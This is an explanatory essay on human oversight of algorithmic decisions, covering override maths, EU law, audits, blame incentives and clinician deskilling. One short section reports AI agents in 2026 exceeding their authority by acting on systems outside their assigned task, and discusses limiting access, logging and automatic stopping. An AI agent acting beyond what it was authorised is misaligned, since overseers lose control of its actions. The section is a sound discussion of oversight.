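Erratic human judgement might at least dilute a biased algorithm's influence. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025), in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, explored this with a computer simulation of four police officers who wander through a population of 1,000 residents. On meeting a resident, an officer has a belief *z*, between 0 and 1, that the resident is guilty. Advice then changes this belief to:

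*z*^β + ε

The officer detains the resident if the result is at least 0.5. A β of 1 is neutral, and a lower β makes officers more likely to detain people. The last term, ε, is random noise, which is zero when the advice comes from an algorithm.

Suppose officers' beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With neutral, noiseless advice, they detain half of the residents they meet. With a β of 0.5, they detain 75%, because any belief above 0.25 now passes the cut-off. If the same biased advice also contains noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, they detain about 67%, so the noise offsets about a third of the increase caused by the bias.

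However, the noise in this model is in a human colleague's advice, not in an overseer's review of an algorithm. The noise reduced correct detentions as well as wrongful ones, so the officers detained fewer people without choosing them any better. An overseer who reversed an algorithm's outputs at random would reverse the same share of its wrong outputs as of its right ones, making *d* equal to *f*. She would reduce error only if the algorithm was wrong more than half the time. That could be true for a group against which the algorithm is severely biased, but repairing or withdrawing it would help that group far more than random reversals.

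### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. The European Commission summarises it as a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a specific law authorises. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

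In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights campaigners, said the proposal would have moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *Assessment of the first draft*, EDRi reported that a draft compromise between member states appeared to have dropped the change by March 2026.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

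This duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for standalone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, but an EU amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) on the law blog Data Protection Report.

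An organisation can formally meet a requirement for human involvement even though the algorithm effectively makes the decisions. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of police in Durham, England, who from 2017 used a program that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the program. The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it made the decisions itself when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

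### The case against oversight duties, and for them

The best-known criticism of rules requiring human oversight is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) by Ben Green, the legal scholar and computer scientist whose laboratory experiments on bail were described earlier. Green examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Worse, he thought, the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift blame to the employee who signs off. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm.

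Good evidence supports Green's first point. Besides the meta-analyses, the EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. But some writers overstate the point. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review, treats Green and Chen's work as proof that people cannot reliably judge an AI's accuracy, though the participants who classified birds judged it well, as did about a tenth of the bail judges. Whether oversight works depends on the person, the information and the task, which is a reason to demand evidence for each use rather than to abandon oversight.

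Green's proposal would also answer an objection to the AI Act. Before the EU adopted the Act, the piece in The Parliament Magazine criticised it for assuming that designers had already made effective oversight possible. The piece called for randomised trials of oversight for every high-risk use, and for a ban on systems whose biases overseers could not prevent.

Dignity is also a reason to involve people, apart from accuracy. Someone facing jail or the loss of her income may want to explain herself to a person who can understand and answer her, even if that person predicts no better than a points table. This reason applies whatever the error rates are. An official who approves her file without reading it does not give her that hearing, though a conversation after an automated decision might.

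Appeals pass the override test more easily, because people mostly appeal when they think a decision is wrong. In Michigan, only 8% of appeals upheld the finding of fraud. If those rulings were right, 92% of the appealed findings were wrong, and *d* ÷ *f* had to exceed only about 0.09 for review to reduce error. Even reversing every appealed finding would then have cut the error rate among those cases to 8%. Still, many people with good grounds never appeal.

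Supporters of oversight also want someone to be accountable for each decision, but the person closest to the decision often has little control over the system. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, an external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm. Staff who do have formal authority to overrule an output may fear the consequences if it later proves right. The managers who chose the system and set its cut-off therefore have to be accountable, as well as the employee who applied it.

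The strongest practical argument for human oversight is that people can handle situations nobody foresaw. In 2016 a Tesla driving on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash killed the driver. A person can recognise a truck in unusual light, but she can prevent a crash only if she is watching and has time to act. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had been driving itself for nearly 20 minutes, and it alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone to respond. To catch rare emergencies, people must stay alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong, and they do this badly.

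### Alternatives to checking every case

An organisation can often use the same people better by giving them fewer cases, for example by having them thoroughly audit a random sample. Michigan eventually reversed 85% of the fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement. If investigators had fully examined 20 of these at random, including the claimants' weekly pay, they could have expected to find about 17 errors, enough to stop the system within weeks.

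As an algorithm's errors become rarer, auditors need to review more cases to find them. Measuring an error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 cases, whether an agency decides 50,000 cases or five million. Auditors need to review about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing even one instance of an error that affects one case in 1,000. An audit helps people outside the sample only if the agency then fixes the cause of the errors and reopens similar cases.

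Auditors can check the overseers in the same way. An agency could estimate *d* and *f* by establishing the right answer for a sample of outputs that staff accepted and a sample that they changed. Gaudeul and colleagues propose reviewing overrides for bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance (*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, 2025). Such data would supply some of the feedback that Berger and colleagues consider missing.

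Another approach is to refer only uncertain cases to people. Suppose an algorithm makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 30 of them fall among the 100 cases in which it is least confident. The overseer corrects 60% of errors and spoils 10% of correct outputs:

| Cases she reviews | Errors left uncorrected | Errors she creates | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 95 | 115 |
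| The 100 least certain | 32 | 7 | 39 |

Her ratio of 6 is far below the 19 she would need for all the cases, so she more than doubles the errors if she oversees all of them. It is well above the 2.3 she needs for the uncertain cases, so she reduces errors by about a fifth if she oversees only those.

Several systems described earlier work somewhat like this. The Swedish screening trial used a second radiologist only for the riskiest scans, and Waymo's cars can contact a remote worker for help. The meta-analyses offer some support for dividing the work. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments in which people and AI had separate, fixed parts of a task, too few for a firm result. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did significantly better than others, but the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of comparisons.

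Referral fails when an algorithm assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will detect an unusual case and refer it to a person, because its designers may not have built in a way to do so. It suggests that a welfare system should alert an official when, for example, someone's income records conflict with what she declared. MiDAS instead treated such conflicts as evidence of fraud. Since no referral rule catches every error, an agency also needs to audit some of the high-confidence cases.

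Organisations can also monitor aggregate figures, such as the number of accusations each week or the share of each group that an algorithm rejects. A sudden change can reveal a faulty update before anyone has examined individual cases. Amsterdam discovered from group figures that its welfare model's bias had reversed in the pilot. But aggregate figures can look normal while individual decisions are wrong, especially if errors in opposite directions cancel out. The AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to have a plan for monitoring them in use, and the European Union's 2026 amendment requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027.

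Audits and monitoring usually find errors after the harm has begun, so they suit decisions that an agency can reverse, such as a benefit debt it has not yet collected. Someone has to check an irreversible decision, such as an operation, before it takes effect, and the organisation should first establish that this person passes the override test.

### When an AI agent exceeds its authority

The test depends on an algorithm producing one output per case, and on somebody eventually being able to say whether it was right. AI agents, programs that carry out long series of actions on a computer, do not fit this description well. In 2026, AI companies reported that some of their agents had exceeded what people had authorised, for example by acting on systems outside their assigned task.

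There is no ready human benchmark for how often AI agents exceed their authority, because employers do not count how often employees do so per task. An agent can also act in hundreds of copies at once, which an employee cannot. An overseer who sees only an agent's finished work may miss an unauthorised step taken along the way, and correcting the result would not undo that step. Oversight of agents therefore depends more on limiting in advance which systems they can reach, recording what they do, and stopping them automatically when they cross a limit than on reviewing their finished work.

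## The incentive to employ people

A reviewer who passes the override test reduces error, but an employer also has to pay her. Suppose again that an algorithm errs on a share *e* of cases, and that she corrects a share *d* of the errors and spoils a share *f* of the correct outputs. If each error does harm worth *H* and reviewing a case costs *w*, she is worth her pay when:

*H* × (*e*·*d* − (1 − *e*)·*f*) > *w*

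If an algorithm errs in 5% of cases, a reviewer who corrects 40% of its errors and spoils 1% of its correct outputs prevents 2 errors per 100 cases and adds 0.95. The net reduction of 1.05 errors per 100 cases is worth $2.10 a case if each error does $200 of harm. If the reviewer earns $30 an hour and spends three minutes on each case, review costs $1.50 a case, so she is worth employing.

If the vendor cuts the algorithm's error rate to 2%, the same reviewer prevents 0.8 errors per 100 cases but adds 0.98, so she would do harm even if she worked for free. Her pay exceeds the value of the harm she prevents once the error rate falls below about 4.3%, although she still reduces errors on balance until it reaches 2.4%.

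A better algorithm can still leave some work for a human reviewer. If it can identify the tenth of cases where its error rate is still 10%, reviewing each of those cases is worth $6.20. But the employer then needs only a tenth of the reviewer's hours.

### Harm the employer does not pay for

An employer usually counts only the harm that it pays for. If it bears half the harm from each error, the reviewer in the first example is worth $1.05 a case to it. It will not pay $1.50 a case for her, even though her work is worth $2.10 a case to everyone affected combined. In the settings described earlier, the employer often bears only a small part of the harm. An applicant whom hiring software wrongly rejects bears most of the loss, and so does a defendant who loses his job while waiting in jail.

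The employer can also gain from a reviewer who makes decisions worse. When the algorithm's error rate is 2%, errors cost $4.00 a case without her and $4.36 with her. Suppose the employer pays for all the harm when the algorithm decides alone, but only half when a person has signed off, because the rest falls on her or her insurer. The employer's share of the error cost then drops from $4.00 to $2.18, and the $1.82 saved is more than the $1.50 she costs. Making the employer pay for all the harm whether or not a person signs off would remove both distortions, but only for errors that somebody discovers.

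*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a worker can be blamed for a system they had little control over. Elish compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators turned off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water when it had too little. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Similarly, after the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and the backup driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had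 failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software drove.

The operators in both cases did make mistakes, and Elish does not claim that companies employ people in order to blame them. Operators also don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six massive overdoses, and the press blamed the software. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had already spent months tracing it to the manufacturer by the time the story became public.

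### Blame and the decision to overrule

Fear of blame also affects which decisions people make. Because of selective labels, critics can blame a judge for a bad release but seldom for a needless detention. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that loan officers face the same imbalance, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. A recommendation can change these decisions by giving the decision-maker something else to blame.

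In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) tested this using a change in Kentucky's bail system. Court staff already scored defendants from 0 to 24 and could tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law kept the same scoring but recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score (13 or less). Judges could still overrule the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

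Albright compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. The gap had already been 6.5 points before the law, because of the "high risk" label and differences in criminal record. The 6.2-point increase in the gap is the estimated effect of the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off avoided money bail, so this effect is an increase of about 40%.

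The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously done in only about 80% of cases. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 30% and 40%. Another check used people with no risk factors who faced minor charges. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the score gave judges almost no new information, yet these people's chance of avoiding money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

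These results fit the idea that judges expected less blame if a release went wrong, because they could say that they had followed the legislature's advice. But Albright did not measure blame directly. Judges may also have wanted to avoid giving a reason, or may have respected the legislature's view. In another version of the abstract, Albright writes more broadly that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions".

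Kentucky's recommendations made judges more lenient, but a recommendation to detain can make them stricter. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow such recommendations just before a competitive partisan election, and that their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards. The extra caution seems to have protected the judges more than the public, because pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

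*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) shows how the prospect of criticism for going against an algorithm's advice can shift a decision. Suppose a judge thinks a release that ends in misconduct is three times as bad as a needless detention. She should release anyone whose risk of misconduct is at most 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. Suppose also that if the algorithm advised detention, a bad release would bring her criticism that she considers twice as bad as a needless detention. Her limit in those cases falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 3 + 2), or about 17%. She will then detain a defendant whose risk she puts at 20%, even if her estimate uses information that the algorithm lacks.

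A reviewer who fears blame overrides the algorithm less often, so she corrects fewer errors but also spoils fewer correct outputs. This could help in the mid-Atlantic bail courts, where most judges' overrides made decisions worse, but it wastes the knowledge of a reviewer whose overrides are usually right. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm give no recommendation when it is unsure, which leaves the reviewer free to use her own information.

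Doctors may face similar pressure from malpractice suits. In an experiment with more than 1,300 people, participants judged a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that such reactions encourage radiologists not to disagree with AI. If radiologists disagreed with it less often, more false alarms like those the London screening panels removed would lead to needless tests.

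Mock jurors blamed radiologists less when told the AI's error rates, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Dismissing a flag looks less careless to someone who knows that most flags are false alarms. In a 2026 experiment, the share of mock jurors who blamed the radiologist also fell, to 53%, when the radiologist had reviewed the scan twice. A second review uses up some of the time that the software saves, but a hospital might pay for it partly as legal protection. The cases were hypothetical, and AJMC (2026) notes that the experiment cannot predict real verdicts or show whether a second review helps when the AI misses the abnormality.

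### Who should have the final say

So far we have assumed that the reviewer works equally hard however good the algorithm is. If she relaxes as it improves, a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the algorithm's error rate falls from 5% to 4%, and she responds by catching only 20% of its errors instead of 40%. The final error rate then rises from 3.95% to 4.16%.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) presents an economic model of this problem. A worker finds a good option with probability *x*, which depends on her effort, and an AI finds one with probability *q*. The AI's option is worth 1 to the employer, and the worker's favourite option is worth slightly less, α, because she and the employer want somewhat different things. For example, a hiring manager might favour people like himself.

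If the AI has the final say, the employer gets its option whenever there is one, and otherwise the worker's:

employer's gain = *q* + (1 − *q*)·*x*·α

If the worker has the final say, she chooses her favourite when she finds it, and otherwise accepts the AI's:

employer's gain = *x*·α + (1 − *x*)·*q*

The worker tries harder when she has the final say, because her effort then always affects the outcome. When the AI decides, her effort matters only if the AI finds nothing. But even when she decides, she does less as the AI improves, because she can fall back on it.

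In the example below, α is 0.9, and the worker would find a good option 90% of the time without any AI. She values the AI's option half as much as her own favourite, and her cost of effort rises with the square of her effort. The employer's gain is out of 100.

| AI finds a good option | Worker finds one, if the AI decides | Employer's gain | Worker finds one, if she decides | Employer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
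| Never | 90% | 81 | 90% | 81 |
| 40% of the time | 54% | 69 | 72% | 76 |
| 80% of the time | 18% | 83 | 54% | 85 |
| 90% of the time | 9% | 91 | 50% | 90 |

An AI that succeeds 40% of the time leaves this employer worse off than no AI would, because the worker's effort falls by more than the AI contributes. At 80%, the AI is useful, but the employer still does slightly better by letting the worker decide. The AI should have the final say only when it is very good. It should take over at a lower success rate if the worker's effort responds less to the AI, or if the worker's aims differ more from the employer's.

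Athey and colleagues also conclude that an employer might deliberately use a less reliable AI than it could, so that workers stay alert. It might also choose an AI whose decisions the workers dislike, so that they work harder to avoid those decisions. In an account of the model written for Stanford's business school, Katharine Miller (2020) gives the example of prejudiced managers advised by an unbiased AI. They might read every application carefully to make a case for the candidate they prefer, which would increase their effort without reducing their prejudice.

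The model is theoretical, and Athey and colleagues did not test it in real workplaces. It also covers only the choice of who decides, and leaves out other ways to motivate people. An employer could instead mix in cases with known answers and pay reviewers for catching the errors in them. That would be safer than weakening a cancer detector, which would certainly miss more tumours and might not make reviewers more attentive.

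### Customers who prefer a person

Employers may also keep people because customers want them. One reason for this preference is algorithm aversion, a term that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced in 2015. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later experiments by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, which suggest that people may dislike an algorithm's consistency rather than the algorithm itself.

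Dietvorst and Bharti found that people care more about the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 than about the difference between errors of 10 and 12. Participants therefore preferred a forecaster with a better chance of being exactly right, even if it had a higher chance of being badly wrong. In one experiment they paid more for such a forecaster even though it performed no better on average.

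This preference can lead a customer to choose the less accurate service. Suppose an algorithm's forecast is always off by 6, while a human expert is right a quarter of the time and off by 10 otherwise. The expert's average error is higher, at 7.5. But if a customer's disappointment equals the square root of the error, it averages 2.37 with the expert and 2.45 with the algorithm. A firm could therefore charge this customer more for the expert.

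Participants also became more likely to rely on their own predictions as the task became more uncertain, even though the algorithm always used the best possible strategy. Some did so while accepting that the algorithm was better on average. People may therefore be most likely to choose human judgement when nobody can predict the outcome well, such as when forecasting next quarter's sales.

When customers bear the consequences themselves, as with financial advice, paying for a less accurate person harms nobody else. A preference for human drivers can harm others, because pedestrians and other motorists share the risk. Not everyone prefers a person, however. Most of the Philippine job applicants who had a choice preferred the voice program.

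### What happens to radiologists' work

Software that does half of a task may save only a small part of a job. In breast screening, for example, trials suggest that software can replace one of the two readers. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, published in January 2026, calculated the effect for Norway using 2024 data from all 16 of its breast centres.

The centres had 70.7 full-time radiologist positions, shared among 95 people. Reading screening mammograms took only 6.5 of those positions, or 9% of the total workload, because the median reading took just 25 seconds. The researchers allowed a minute per reading to avoid underestimating the work. Radiologists spent the rest of their time on tasks such as examining women with symptoms, discussing doubtful scans and assessing women called back for tests.

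Replacing one reader everywhere would save about 3.3 positions, or 4.5% of the workload. That is about a fifth of a position per centre, too little for most centres to employ one fewer radiologist. But at one centre, reading took up 21% of the workload, so replacing one reader there would save about a tenth of the centre's workload.

Extra work elsewhere could cancel the saving. If software raised the share of women recalled from 3.2% to 5.5%, the additional assessments would require about 4.6 positions, more than the 3.3 saved. The Swedish trial suggests that recalls need not rise nearly that much. But when software replaced the second reader in the London study, the number of scans needing arbitration rose by 53%. The same increase in Norway would require about 1.5 positions, nearly half of the saving.

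Norway and the rest of Europe also have too few breast radiologists, so centres are likely to use any time saved for other patients. European guidelines call for two readings, and the researchers understand the AI Act to require human oversight, so they think software can currently replace at most one of the two readers. They estimated working time and did not measure how many radiologists hospitals employed after adopting the software. Employment could fall further if regulators allowed software to clear low-risk scans alone, or if it took over the slower parts of the job.

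### Skills that fade without practice

Even if software does not replace doctors, they may get worse at working without it. The clearest sign of this is in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can highlight suspected growths on the screen. A Polish study published in 2025 measured how often doctors found adenomas without such software, before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% of colonoscopies, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

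This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or doctors may have had less time for each examination. The review therefore treats the result as a reason for further testing, not as proof that the software caused the fall.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using the software, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the shares were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors'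 final rate was about the same as their initial rate.

The Norwegian results make a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, but they do not rule out a smaller loss. The Polish fall corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, while the 95% confidence intervals in Norway run from 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced doctors and from 0.79 to 1.34 for the others. The two studies also counted different growths. The Norwegian doctors averaged only about 130 colonoscopies each with the software, and years of routine use might have a larger effect.

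Learning with the software may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with it got better results in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

Lost skill can matter in an emergency, as an aviation accident shows. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up when the plane was stalling, although pilots learn to push it down. The plane crashed less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Elish notes that the two junior pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated planes, and cites human factors research showing that skills fade when automation takes over. Confusing alarms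 and controls also contributed to the crash. Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

Lost skill weakens oversight because a reviewer has to recognise a wrong output before she can correct it. If the reviewer in the first example catches 30% of errors instead of 40%, the value of her work falls from $2.10 a case to $1.10. That is less than the $1.50 she costs, so the employer has a reason to dismiss her, even though its own software may have caused the decline. Her skill is worth much more if the algorithm fails. If a faulty update raised its error rate to 20%, she would prevent $14.40 of harm a case with her old skill and $10.40 with her reduced skill. An employer that looks only at ordinary months will overlook that difference, and may be unable to hire skilled replacements quickly if its competitors have also stopped training reviewers.

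Regular practice without the software could preserve these skills, but doctors would miss some adenomas that they would have found with it. In one randomised trial that the review describes, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a hospital with similar results switched the software off for a tenth of its colonoscopies, doctors would find adenomas in about 14 fewer patients out of every 1,000. Practising on recorded examinations or a simulator would avoid these misses, provided the skill carries over to real patients.
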